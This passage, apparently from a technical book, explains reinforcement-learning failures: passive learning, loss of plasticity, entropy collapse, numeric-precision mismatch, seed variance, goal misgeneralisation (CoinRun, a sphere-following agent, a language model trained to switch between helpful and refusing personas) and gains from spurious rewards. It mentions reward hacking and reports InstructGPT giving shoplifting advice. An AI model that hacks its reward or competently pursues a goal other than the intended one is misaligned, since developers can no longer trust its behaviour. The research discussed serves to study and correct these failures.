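Every entry in this log is correct, and removing any one of the three ingredients stops the growth. If the log also contained the stop at position 2, as a log of the robot's own experience would, each update from that step would multiply w by 0.6, and the estimates would shrink to zero. If the algorithm kept a separate number for each position, the estimate for position 1 would settle at 1.8, which is wrong but finite. If it used the actual total reward as its target, w would fall by a tenth with every update.

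### A passive learner on an active learner's data

Fujimoto and colleagues had found that an offline policy performed worse than the policy that collected its data, even though both learned from the same growing log. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) investigated why in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained pairs of agents on 57 Atari games with Double DQN, a standard algorithm that estimates a value for each possible action. In each pair, the active agent played the game, and both agents learned from its experience in identical batches, in the same order. The passive agent played only in tests, and it didn't learn from them. The agents' networks had the same architecture and differed only in their random initial weights. Each run lasted 200 million steps.

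The passive agent generally failed to learn to play well. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in an average of more than 75% of situations. Their value estimates tended to agree for the actions the active agent usually took, but less for the others. In about 12 of the 57 games, the passive agent strongly overestimated some values, and the overestimates grew as training went on.

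Divergence could explain this failure, so Ostrovski and colleagues tested that explanation on four of the games. They trained the passive agent on targets computed by the active agent's network, so the passive agent's own estimates no longer fed back into its training. The overestimation disappeared, but the passive agent still failed in all but the easiest games. Bootstrapping therefore made the errors larger but was not their main cause.

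A second version of the experiment removed the difference in starting networks. The researchers trained one agent normally for a while and then copied it. One copy stopped learning but kept playing, and the other trained on the resulting games. The second copy started with the same good policy that generated its data, yet its performance fell rapidly in all but the easiest games. It collapsed just as badly when they trained it to predict the total rewards in those games, without bootstrapping.

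The active agent had learned well from the same batches, so the data were neither wrong nor too few in themselves, but it mattered which agent had generated them. An active agent corrects its overestimates by acting on them, but the passive agent overrates different actions, which the active agent has no reason to try. When the active agent acted at random more often, the passive agent did substantially better relative to it. When 10–20% of the passive agent's training data came from its own play, the gap between the two agents shrank considerably, and with half it disappeared. Training the passive agent for more updates on the same data made it worse.

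Whether a log is good enough therefore depends on the learner. A correct and varied log can still lack the evidence that would expose a particular network's mistakes. Ostrovski and colleagues conjecture that deep reinforcement learning is unstable on almost any fixed dataset unless the algorithm has strong safeguards. BCQ, for example, restricts the policy to actions that resemble those in the log. Their own experiments used a buffer of a million steps. Others had more success with logs of 200 million, and Ostrovski's team suspects that the larger size is the reason. In their tests, enlarging the buffer mostly slowed the passive agent's decline but didn't stop it.

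### Losing the ability to learn

An agent can also collect useful experience and be unable to learn from it. Researchers call this loss of plasticity. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trace one form of it to the agent's earliest experience:

1. At the start of training, the replay buffer holds only a few steps, and the agent trains on them again and again.
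2. The network fits these steps too closely, which makes it harder to change later.
3. The policy behaves poorly, so it collects less useful experience.
4. New experience enters the buffer, but the network makes little use of it.

A buffer that keeps everything makes this worse, because the oldest steps have the most chances to appear in a batch. In a run of a million steps with uniform random sampling, the algorithm will use step 1,000 about ten times as often as step 500,000.

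To find out how much damage early training can do, Nikishin and colleagues used quadruped-run, a task in which a simulated four-legged robot learns to run. They trained the agent with Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), which normally makes one update per step. In an extreme version of the experiment, the agent collected 100 steps, made 100,000 updates on them and then trained normally. It still had not recovered after almost a million new steps.

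Their swap experiment used a milder setting of nine updates per step, which still made the agent perform poorly. An engineer reading its logs might have concluded that it had explored badly. The researchers then restarted the agent with a new, random network and the failing agent's data as its initial buffer. Over 10 runs, the new agent improved rapidly and approached the best possible performance, so the failing agent's data were good enough and the fault was in its network.

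Both agents started with a random network, so a fresh start alone can't explain the difference. But the failing agent made its first updates on data from a handful of steps, whereas the new one could draw on a large buffer from the beginning.

The two swap experiments seem to contradict each other, probably because the agent given another agent's data could act in only one of them. A passive agent did badly with a successful agent's data. The new agent in Nikishin and colleagues' experiment did well with a failing agent's data, but it also acted, and so could test its own mistakes. Their result therefore doesn't establish that the old data would have been enough without any new experience.

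The remedy was to reset part or all of the network at regular intervals while keeping the replay buffer. The table gives the average of the middle half of the results, with 95% confidence intervals. The Atari and robot scores use different scales.

| Algorithm and tasks | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| SPR, 26 Atari games | 0.380 (0.36–0.39) | 0.478 (0.46–0.51) |
| SAC, simulated robots with exact measurements | 501 (389–609) | 656 (549–753) |
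| DrQ, simulated robots with camera images | 569 (475–662) | 762 (704–815) |

The intervals for SAC overlap, so that result is less certain than the other two. Resets also didn't help much on tasks where the agent was already learning well. When the researchers emptied the buffer at each reset, performance got much worse. An engineer who deletes the "bad" data in response to this failure would therefore discard the part that still works.

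### Entropy collapse

A policy's entropy measures how varied its outputs are. For a language model with prompt x and answer y, it is

H(π) = −E[ log π(y | x) ].

A policy's entropy measures how widely it spreads its probability over possible answers, and is close to zero when the policy nearly always gives the same answer. Entropy collapse is a rapid fall in entropy towards zero before the policy has found a good solution.

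Suppose a model can solve mathematics problems by method A or method B. Method A works more often on easy problems, but only B works on hard ones. At first the model uses A 90% of the time, so 43% of eight-answer groups for hard problems contain no B (0.9⁸). Training on the easy problems raises A's share to 99%, and now 92% of groups for hard problems contain no B. Every answer in those groups is wrong, so GRPO makes no update from them. The model could have learned to use B on hard problems, but it now tries B too rarely. Its logs contain thousands of failed attempts with a single method, so the hard problems look unsolvable.

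Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, discuss an approximate formula from earlier research for the change in entropy after one update:

H(new) − H(old) ≈ −Cov( log π(y | x), A(x, y) ),

where A is the advantage and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. If the answers that the model already considers likely also earn the most reward, entropy falls. If unlikely answers earn more, it rises. Some loss of entropy is therefore a normal result of learning from a correct reward, because a competent model usually gives its correct answers a high probability.

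The formula leaves out clipping, which caps the gain from each update. With a typical limit of 20%, a token's probability can rise from 0.5 to about 0.6 before the cap applies, but from 0.01 to only 0.012, so rare alternatives recover slowly. A common remedy raises only the upper limit. Verma tried this on a search agent whose entropy had collapsed at step 30 and found that it wasn't enough on its own. Two earlier fixes had made the entropy explode instead.

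Researchers disagree about how harmful low entropy is. Some try to prevent it, while others have reduced entropy on purpose and reported better results. Chen and colleagues conclude that lower entropy by itself doesn't guarantee an improvement. This seems plausible, since the effect of narrowing a policy depends on which answers remain. A fall in entropy is therefore a reason to look at the answers, but it isn't enough to diagnose a failure.

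In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) observed a collapse of this kind in language models that act over several turns. They trained small models on four tasks: choosing between two slot machines, pushing boxes in the puzzle game Sokoban, crossing a slippery frozen lake, and shopping on a simulated website. In the slot-machine and Sokoban tasks, the models improved at first and then collapsed. In the slot-machine task, the models reasoned about the choice in different ways early on, but later repeated the same phrases. Wang and colleagues call this an "Echo Trap" because the model reinforces patterns in its own earlier output.

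The spread of rewards within groups sometimes narrowed before training collapsed. With proximal policy optimization on the frozen lake, it dropped sharply at step 40, while the average reward didn't collapse until step 90. The size of the gradient, the proposed change to the network, also began to spike at step 90, after which recovery was unlikely. In Sokoban, the spread and the average fell together at around step 10, so there was no warning. A narrow spread doesn't always mean that training is failing, because rewards also become equal when a model solves everything. On the frozen lake, performance was near its best when the spread fell. Entropy didn't always fall before a collapse. In the slot-machine and Sokoban runs with GRPO, it rose rapidly or changed erratically.

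Wang and colleagues then trained only on the starting situations where the model's rewards varied most. With the top 75%, the frozen-lake run stayed stable for 140 steps instead of 100, and with the top 50% it didn't collapse at all. The benefit was smaller with GRPO. The developers' tasks and rewards stayed the same, so under the working definition the filter corrected the training. But it also changed which tasks the model practised on, so an engineer could reasonably call it better data selection.

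### Two programs, one model

One fault allows a cleaner test because the learning algorithm and the task selection can both stay the same. The program that generates a language model's answers and the program that computes its updates load the same network, so they should give every token the same probability. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that they often don't. When they used two popular programs, vLLM for generation and FSDP for training, some tokens had a probability of 1 in one and 0 in the other.

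Much of the disagreement comes from rounding. Computers store each number with limited precision, and the two programs round differently because they do the same calculation in a different order or with differently optimised code. These errors can add up over a long answer. If the training program's probability were 0.1% higher than the other program's at every token, its probability for an answer of 1,000 tokens would be 2.7 times as high, and for 8,000 tokens about 3,000 times as high. Real errors go in both directions and partly cancel, but the mismatch still grows with length.

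The update rule assumes that the current policy produced the answers. Because of the mismatch, a slightly different policy produced them, so the updates are biased even when every reward is correct. Yao and colleagues correct for this by multiplying each token's update by the ratio of the token's probabilities under the two policies, capping large ratios.

*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead changes the number format, from BF16 to FP16. BF16, the usual format for training language models, can represent very large and very small numbers but is imprecise. The next number it can store after 1 is about 1.0078. FP16, an older format of the same size, covers a smaller range but is eight times as precise, so its next number after 1 is about 1.001.

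To rule out faulty or impossible questions, the researchers had the starting model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, answer each question in a mathematics dataset 40 times. They kept the 1,460 questions that it got right between 20% and 80% of the time. The model could therefore solve every question, and a sound training method should bring its accuracy on this set close to 100%. They ran the tests in two training frameworks, VeRL and Oat:

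| Number format and method | Highest training accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| BF16, variant of GRPO | 73% (VeRL), 84% (Oat) | Collapsed |
| BF16, with Yao and colleagues' correction | 82% (VeRL), 88% (Oat) | Collapsed |
| BF16, with a correction for whole answers | 95% | Stable, but slow |
| FP16, simple policy gradient | 99% | Stable |

With FP16, the algorithms performed almost equally well, including the GRPO variant that had collapsed with BF16. The questions, answer key and verifier were the same in both cases. The starting model also scored about the same in either format before training (50.4% and 50.6% on one mathematics competition), so FP16 didn't simply make it better at answering. These results are strong evidence that the collapse was a training failure.

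Qi and colleagues also tested whether the mismatch was the cause. When they kept BF16 for training but generated the answers with 32-bit numbers, the collapse also disappeared, although generation took nearly three times as long. In the runs that collapsed, the mismatch grew beforehand, so it may be a warning sign. FP16 also made training more stable for larger models, including one with 14 billion parameters. They don't claim that FP16 is always the best choice, since its smaller range may cause problems in very large models.

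Without this test, an engineer who saw the run peak at 73% might have decided that the remaining 27% of the questions were too hard or had wrong answers in the key. The selection of questions had ruled out the first explanation, and the success with FP16 makes the second very unlikely.

### Instability after tool calls

Sometimes training goes wrong without any sign in the usual measurements. Microsoft's *Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* (2026) describes training runs for agents that use tools, such as a search engine. The reward, loss, entropy and average distance from the reference policy all looked stable, but on text that followed a tool's output, the ratios between the new and the reference probabilities became more and more extreme.

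The average ratio can hide this. Suppose 99% of tokens have a ratio of 0.9 and 1% have a ratio of 10.9. The average is 1, the same as if the two policies agreed. But the variance of the update depends on the average of the squared ratios, which is about 2, so the update is roughly twice as noisy, and a few tokens account for most of the noise. Microsoft therefore recommends measuring the extreme ratios, separately for text before and after tool calls.

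According to Microsoft, engineers often blame the optimiser for this kind of instability, and the resulting fixes delay the failure but don't reliably prevent it. The evidence is much weaker than Qi and colleagues', because Microsoft reproduced the pattern only in small, short experiments and gives few numbers. Restricting what the tools could return, which changes the observations, also suppressed the extreme ratios. If the tools were returning what they should, the restriction is a workaround for a training fault. If they were returning pages of irrelevant text, the fault could equally be in the data.

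### Differences between seeds

A run can also turn out badly by chance. The seed fixes random choices such as the network's starting values and the actions that the policy tries. *GzDRL* (2026), a system for training simulated robots, reports ten training runs on a hovering task in which only the seed varied. Five runs with the same seed produced identical learning curves, while the curves from five runs with different seeds spread widely.

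Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) showed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* that chance differences between training runs can look like a real effect. They trained the same algorithm ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, and changed only the random seed. They then split the runs into two groups of five and compared the average learning curves. A standard statistical test found a clear difference (t = −9.09, p = 0.0016). A typical split might not look so different, since there are 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five. But a team that had trained five runs on old data and five on new data could have obtained the same result by chance and credited the data.

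The software can matter even more. Henderson and colleagues also compared three published implementations of this algorithm on the same robot, with networks of the same size. The average scores over five runs were 1,939, 834 and 205. Someone who had tried only the third might have suspected a problem with the reward or the task.

The learning process can still break down in classical reinforcement learning. In *RLDISCOVER* (2026), a standard algorithm trained to land a simulated spacecraft scored between −31.6 and 180.0 across three random seeds, and crashed with one of them.

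Recent results for language models vary much less. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports three GRPO runs for each of two model sizes. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, the standard deviation between seeds was 0.46 percentage points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 0.44 for the 7-billion-parameter model. In *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), which trains models to carry out tasks with tools, average scores differed between repeated runs by up to 1.6 points on familiar kinds of task and by 2.0 points on unfamiliar ones. Most of the variation on individual benchmarks came from the evaluation, because the same trained model scores differently when tested twice.

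One likely reason for the smaller spread is that these runs all start from the same pretrained model, while a classical agent usually starts from random weights. The figures also come from training setups that worked. Results from a setup close to collapse might vary much more, since training could collapse with one seed and succeed with another.

Even a small spread between seeds matters when the effect being measured is small. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compares GRPO with a modified version on competition mathematics. With three different seeds, GRPO solved 8.4%, 7.6% and 8.7% of the problems on the first attempt, and the modified version solved 8.3%, 8.6% and 8.2%. The modification appears to help if you look only at the second seed and to hurt if you look only at the third.

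*Why2Speak* (2026) compares a reward for accuracy with one for faithful reasoning, scoring how much the model's behaviour depends on its written reasoning. Across three seeds, the scores were 0.046, −0.070 and 0.110 with the accuracy reward, and 0.080, 0.110 and 0.063 with the faithfulness reward. The averages differ by about 0.06, but the runs with the accuracy reward differ among themselves by as much as 0.18. A team that ran each reward only once might blame the reward for a difference that came from the seed.

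Changing the seed can also change the data. *WinDOM* (2026), a project on models that operate graphical interfaces, repeated its best GRPO run with three seeds, and accuracy varied by 0.4 to 0.9 points depending on the benchmark. In the project's software, the seed determined the order of the tasks, the random choices during generation, and which 8,000 tasks from a larger set were used for training. A bad result with one seed could therefore come from an unlucky selection of tasks, and the team would need separate seeds for selection and training to find out whether it did.

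## A correct reward and the wrong goal

A policy can learn the wrong goal even when its reward is correct, its data are accurate and its training runs smoothly. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a failure that occurs in situations unlike those the agent trained on. The agent still acts skilfully but earns little reward, because it behaves as if it were maximising a different reward.

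During training, the two rewards must have favoured much the same behaviour. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses a stricter condition, calling a training environment ambiguous between two goals if both have the same optimal policies in every training situation. An engineer who watches an optimal policy in such an environment can't tell which of the two goals it has learned.

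### Neither reward hacking nor incompetence

An agent that hacks its reward gets a high score, like the boat that circled in a lagoon. Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent whose goal has misgeneralised gets a low score in the new situation from the same reward function that trained it. Engineers can therefore tell the two failures apart by computing the reward in that situation.

To distinguish goal misgeneralisation from incompetence, they have to look at the behaviour itself. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes with each episode. It earns reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. In training, a partner that knew the order often went ahead, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then tested two changes:

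- They turned the agent's view upside down. It got stuck near the top of the map, so it had lost its competence.
- They replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it skilfully past every obstacle and collected penalty after penalty. It did far worse than a policy that moved at random, although it could observe its own penalties.

Shah and colleagues use the term "goal misgeneralisation" only if the agent is also capable of the intended task in the new situation. They define a "goal" as a task that the behaviour accomplishes, and they don't assume that the network represents the goal internally.

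An incompetent agent and an agent with the wrong goal need different remedies. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans ahead with a model of how the world works. Improving that model would probably make the agent more competent, but an agent with the wrong goal would then pursue that goal more effectively.

### The coin at the end of the level

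The best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a platform game from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward.

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the end, and tested it on levels with the coin in a random place. The agent generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

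In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and measured success on 50,000 test levels. Their agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, but a simple program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%, because the coin often lies on the way. The researchers think the 3.6-point difference may only reflect the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and traps. In one level, the agent reached the right-hand wall and kept jumping there, with the coin visible behind it.

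Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. Doing this in 2% of the levels, or about 2,000 out of 100,000, greatly reduced the failure, and larger shares reduced it further. They didn't test shares between 0 and 2%.

### A language model with two policies

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built a similar failure into a language model. They used Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, and 375 multiple-choice questions. Each question appeared twice, once labeled "Distribution: A" and once labeled "Distribution: B". They wrote answers for two characters. Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, while Bob does the opposite. After supervised training on these answers, the model responded as each character about half the time.

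The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning on questions with label A only, using a reward that correctly scored its answers. Accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 under label A and fell from 0.40 to 0 under label B. The model now almost always answered as Alice. It still had the knowledge it needed under label B, because the questions were identical under both labels. When the researchers trained on label B instead, the model answered as Bob and accuracy under label A collapsed.

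The researchers saw the same pattern in a version where the unhelpful character gives the letter after the correct one instead of refusing. This is a clearer example of competent behaviour, because refusing takes little skill, while giving the next letter requires knowing the correct one. The researchers designed the model to fail, so the experiment shows that such a failure is possible but not how common it is.

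Cases that arise outside designed experiments are harder to interpret. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suspect that its training questions were mostly harmless, so "give an informative answer" and "give an informative answer if the request is harmless" led to the same behaviour. But OpenAI told its labellers to put helpfulness above harmlessness during training, so they may have preferred the harmful answers. If they did, the reward was wrong and this isn't goal misgeneralisation.

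### The argument for a data failure

One argument is that the training levels caused the failure. If the coin is always at the end, the rewards in the training data can't distinguish "get the coin" from "run to the end", and adding a few levels with the coin elsewhere fixes the problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses CoinRun as an example of a model drawing wrong general lessons from its training data, which fits this view.

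The data can't distinguish the goals in the original CoinRun experiment, but in some other cases it can. In another game from Shah and colleagues, an agent earns reward for apples and loses reward when monsters catch it. Shields protect the agent but earn nothing. In training episodes of 25 steps, monsters were almost always around, so collecting shields made sense. In tests of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then went on collecting shields it no longer needed. The training data contained evidence against this goal, because the agent had been rewarded for apples and never for shields, but the evidence was too weak. Training on episodes of 100 steps solved the problem.

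Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, measured how much evidence an agent needs to learn the right goal. In one of their games, a mouse earns a reward of 1 for finding cheese in a maze, and the cheese is usually in the top left corner. With ordinary training, the mouse learned to go to the corner instead of to the cheese unless the cheese was elsewhere in at least about 10% of levels. The threshold was also about 10% in a game with keys and chests, but only 1% in a game where the cheese is usually on a dish.

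A small share of levels that distinguish the right goal from the wrong one can be too little, because pursuing the wrong goal barely lowers the average reward in training. If the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of levels, a mouse that always runs to the corner fails in all of those levels but still earns about 99% of the best possible average. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that training may settle on the wrong goal if the share of such levels is no larger than the shortfall in average reward at which training stops improving the policy.

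Varying the training tasks cures the fault in all these games, provided that the developers vary the right feature. Barzdukas and colleagues built another model with six labels instead of two. After training on any three of them, it refused to answer under the other three. Its training tasks were more varied than before, but they didn't include the labels on which it failed.

### The argument for a training failure

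The other side attributes the failure to the learner. Every observation and reward in CoinRun was accurate, and "get the coin" fitted them as well as "run to the end" did, so something in the learner must have favoured one over the other. Maier and colleagues argue more generally that a finite sample always leaves the learning problem underspecified, so the learner's inductive bias, meaning its built-in preferences, determines how it generalises.

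The records were accurate, but there could still be a data failure if they left out something that matters, as the warehouse log left out the left-hand aisle.

One way to test the claim about the learner's bias is to see whether a different learner would learn another goal from the same levels. A single CoinRun run provides some evidence that it would. The algorithm trained an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which predicts how much reward to expect. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level passable, the critic's prediction was highest just before the wall, where the coin used to be. The actor kept going through the wall all 114 times it got there. The critic had learned to associate the wall with reward, while the actor had learned to keep going right, even though both had trained on the same levels.

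In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line in a small maze, changing only the random seed. They then gave each agent a choice between a green line and a yellow gem. Many chose the line, others chose the gem, and most still moved around the maze competently. The researchers attribute this split to the way images store yellow as a mixture of red and green. An agent that had learned to find the yellow line by its green component would go to the green line, while one that had relied on red would go to the gem.

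The seed determined both the network's starting values and the training mazes, so the networks weren't all trained on the same mazes. But none of the mazes contained a line of another colour, so none favoured shape over colour. A cleaner test would keep the mazes fixed and vary only the starting values.

The order of training can matter too. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained maze agents to reach one object, then trained them to reach another. If the objects shared a feature, such as colour, swapping the two stages could substantially change which objects the agents preferred afterwards. Preferences from the first stage also persisted through the second.

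Barzdukas and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why small initial preferences matter. They model a system as a mixture of fixed policies, where wᵢ is the share of policy i, and training changes only the shares. If policies i and j both earn the highest reward r*, and J is the current average reward, their model implies that

d/dt log(wᵢ / wⱼ) = (wᵢ − wⱼ)(r* − J).

Suppose an agent runs to the end in 50% of its attempts, goes for the coin in 30% and gets stuck in 20%. In training, the first two behaviours both earn 1 and getting stuck earns 0, so J is 0.8. The right-hand side is then 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. This is positive, so running to the end becomes even more common relative to going for the coin. The two earn the same reward, but training reinforces running to the end more often because the agent does it more often.

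The learner's bias is therefore real, but in a language model it may come from earlier training data. The preference for Alice or Bob came from answers that the researchers had written for an earlier stage of training. An engineer who examined only the reinforcement learning would attribute the preference to the learner, and would have to examine the earlier stage to trace it to those answers.

### What the swap experiments show

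The cheese experiments come close to the test that the working definition requires, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the levels and the training method separately. Their alternative methods choose practice levels by regret, the difference between the best possible score in a level and the mouse's own score:

regret = best possible return − actual return.

A mouse that always runs to the corner has a regret of 0 when the cheese is there and up to 1 when it isn't. The software keeps the levels with the highest regret for more practice, so the rare informative levels, where the cheese is elsewhere, become common. This method counts as a change to the training because the software only selects from levels the developers supply.

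| Levels with the cheese elsewhere | Ordinary training | Regret-based training |
|---|---|---|
| None | Wrong goal | Wrong goal, unless the software can create such levels |
| 1% | Wrong goal | Right goal |
| About 10% | Right goal | Right goal |

Starting from 1%, either correction is enough. The failure needs both a set of levels that barely penalises the wrong goal and a learner that favours that goal, so it has a joint cause and neither side can be singled out as the one at fault. But it isn't a joint failure under the working definition, because the engineers need to correct only one side.

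When no training levels had the cheese away from the corner, the regret-based methods had none to select. They succeeded only when the software could also edit levels to move the cheese, which amounts to supplying new tasks. A lucky random seed might also produce an agent with the right goal, but the engineers would need levels with the cheese elsewhere to check, and they could train on any such levels they had.

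Armstrong and colleagues report that a different learner reached 71.70% in CoinRun. It explored 50 levels where the coin had been moved, without receiving any reward, and produced two guesses about the true goal. A person chose between them, and the agent then trained on more such levels. Because it had new levels and new information about the goal, the result doesn't show that a better learner could have succeeded with the original data. The result is also hard to check because the algorithm belongs to the researchers' company.

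Blaming the data is reasonable if the developers can say what the levels should have contained. One can then argue that a preference for easy goals isn't a fault and that changing the learner is only a workaround. But CoinRun's designers put the coin at the end on purpose, so its levels are unrepresentative only if the agent is also meant to find coins elsewhere. No training set can vary everything. Shah and colleagues imagine a scheduling assistant, trained before the COVID-19 pandemic, that learns to book restaurants rather than to schedule meetings wherever its user prefers. Few developers would have thought to include a pandemic in its training data.

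### Choosing the cheaper correction

Engineers can still ask which correction is easier to make. In CoinRun, a program generates the levels, so moving the coin in 2,000 of them takes almost no work. In the game with monsters and shields, the successful correction required episodes four times as long.

Regret-based training is more attractive when informative situations are rare but do occur, because nobody has to identify them in advance. It needs a reward that is correct in those situations and a good estimate of the best possible score. In the keys-and-chests game, one version that estimated the best score from past attempts did worse than ordinary training. Most real tasks have no program that can calculate the exact best score, but when one did so by solving each maze, the most advanced version worked in all three games at every nonzero share the researchers tested, down to 0.001%.

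Sometimes the data needed to correct a model don't exist yet. Barzdukas and colleagues also built a model whose behaviour depended on the year attached to a task. Training on tasks from 2025 improved its answers for that year but not for 2026 or 2027, and further training on tasks from 2026 didn't improve its answers for 2027. If its developers only added each new year's tasks, the model would still fail on the next year's, so they would have to change the training or correct the earlier data that caused this behaviour.

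## A disputed case: language models that improved under random or wrong rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported that a language model rewarded by coin toss improved by 21.4 percentage points on a mathematics test. The theory of random reward noise predicts no such improvement, because J is zero when the reward is unrelated to whether answers are right, and the policy then only drifts. Five later studies looked for the cause in the learning algorithm, the test questions, the labels or the starting model.

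Shao and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, and trained it with GRPO on questions from one dataset. They compared five rewards:

- Correct: the answer earns 1 if it matches the answer key.
- Majority vote: the untrained model answers each question 64 times, and its most common answer serves as the key.
- Wrong: the researchers keep only questions where the most common answer is wrong, and the policy earns 1 for giving that wrong answer.
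- Random: every answer earns 1 or 0 with equal probability.
- Format: the answer earns 1 if it puts something in the box that the prompt asks for, right or wrong.

They then tested the model on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, of which it had solved 49.4% before training.

| Reward | Gain after 300 steps (points) |
|---|---|
| Correct | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | 27.1 |
| Wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | 21.4 |
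| Format | 13.8 |

Unlike Qwen models, Llama and OLMo models hardly improved with random or wrong rewards, and some got worse. Shao and colleagues also tried two published methods that need few or no labels. Both worked well on Qwen models but often failed on the others.

### Code and clipping

Shao and colleagues suspected that the model already had a better way of solving problems and that training made it use that way more often. They didn't claim that random rewards taught it mathematics.

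One candidate was the use of code. Before training, 65% of the model's answers to MATH-500 contained Python, although the model couldn't run it and had to predict the output. It got 60.9% of those answers right, compared with 28.0% of the others. After training with random rewards, up to 95.6% of its answers contained code. To check whether code was a cause, the researchers made the model begin every answer with a sentence saying it would solve the problem in Python. This raised accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. The same sentence cut the accuracy of a Llama model from 36.8% to 15.2%.

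Code can't be the whole explanation, though. When the researchers withheld the reward from any answer that contained Python, the format reward stopped helping, but the wrong-answer reward raised the MATH-500 score as much as before.

It was also unclear how random rewards could favour any behaviour, since a coin toss is as likely to discourage code as to encourage it. Shao and colleagues pointed to clipping, the limit on how much an update can change a token's probability. A worked example by Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, shows how a limit of 20% could create a bias:

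1. Random rewards push each token's probability up about as often as down, so without a limit the pushes cancel on average.
2. If a token starts at 0.5, its limits are 0.4 and 0.6. Above 0.6, the algorithm ignores further upward pushes and only the downward ones count. Below 0.4, the reverse happens. The two effects balance.
3. If a token starts at 0.85, its limits are 0.68 and 1.02. No probability can exceed 1, so the upper limit never applies. The lower one still does, and below 0.68 only upward pushes count.
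4. On balance, tokens that were already very likely become likelier.

Clipping would therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. This would help Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which already tends to solve problems in ways that work on the test, but would do little for a model without those tendencies.

Shao and colleagues tested this by switching clipping off in three different ways. None of those runs reproduced the improvement within 650 steps, while the run with clipping did. But when they repeated the training without clipping using other seeds, performance rose or fell by chance, which weakens the comparison. They left the exact mechanism to future work in the first version of the paper, but give clipping as the explanation in the February 2026 revision. They also warn that large gains on Qwen models may not reflect "genuine capability improvements".

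### Leaked test questions

Wu and colleagues proposed contamination as a simpler cause. MATH-500 was public long before Qwen2.5, and its problems circulate online with their solutions. If they were in the model's pretraining data (the huge amounts of text it was first trained on), reinforcement learning might only have made it recall the answers more often.

Researchers tested for memorisation by giving models the first 60% of each problem and letting them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the remaining text exactly for 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems, and Llama3.1-8B for 3.8%. Qwen also correctly answered 53.6% of these incomplete problems. On a version of LiveMathBench published after the model's release, Qwen completed none of the problems and answered 2% correctly.

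That 53.6% is higher than the 49.4% that Shao and colleagues measured with complete problems. The model did better with 40% of the text missing partly because Wu and colleagues left out the chat template, the standard wrapping around a user's message. This base model had never trained on the template, and adding it sharply lowered its score. According to Wu and colleagues, much of the apparent gain from training was the model adapting to the template and returning to the score it could reach without it. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post by the *Spurious Rewards* team, switching to an irrelevant prompt improved the MATH-500 result by 19.4% with no reinforcement learning, which supports the idea that the starting score was too low.

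Memorisation and an unfamiliar template are separate problems, because a model that has memorised a solution may still fail to present it in the expected form.

Wu and colleagues then needed problems that no model could have memorised. They wrote a program that generates random arithmetic expressions with up to 20 steps, and trained the model on 700 problems with 5 steps and, separately, 700 with 10. The answers often have many decimals, so a reward for exact matches would almost always have been zero. For the correct reward, they therefore used partial credit. If a is the model's answer and b the right one, then, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero,

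r = 1 − 0.5 · min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|a − b| / |b|, 1).

If the right answer is 200, an answer of 199.5 earns about 0.75. With this reward, the model improved steadily and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. With random rewards, training was unstable and did not reliably improve performance. When the reward favoured wrong answers over right ones, performance collapsed.

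This is good evidence against the idea that a mathematically strong model improves under any reward. It is weaker evidence that memorisation caused the gains on MATH-500, because the new problems differ in other ways too. They are pure arithmetic with awkward decimals, and the model was typically unsure of the right answer. If the clipping argument is right, random rewards should do little when the model is unsure, whether because it has never seen the problem or because the problem is hard.

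The original results also hint at contamination. On AIME 2024, random rewards raised the score by 10.2 points and correct rewards by 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose problems appeared after the models' training data ended, the incorrect and weak rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better. Given 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 20% of the 2024 problems and none of the 2025 ones. Ten points on a 30-problem test is only three problems, but the completion results also suggest contamination.

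### Memory inside the network

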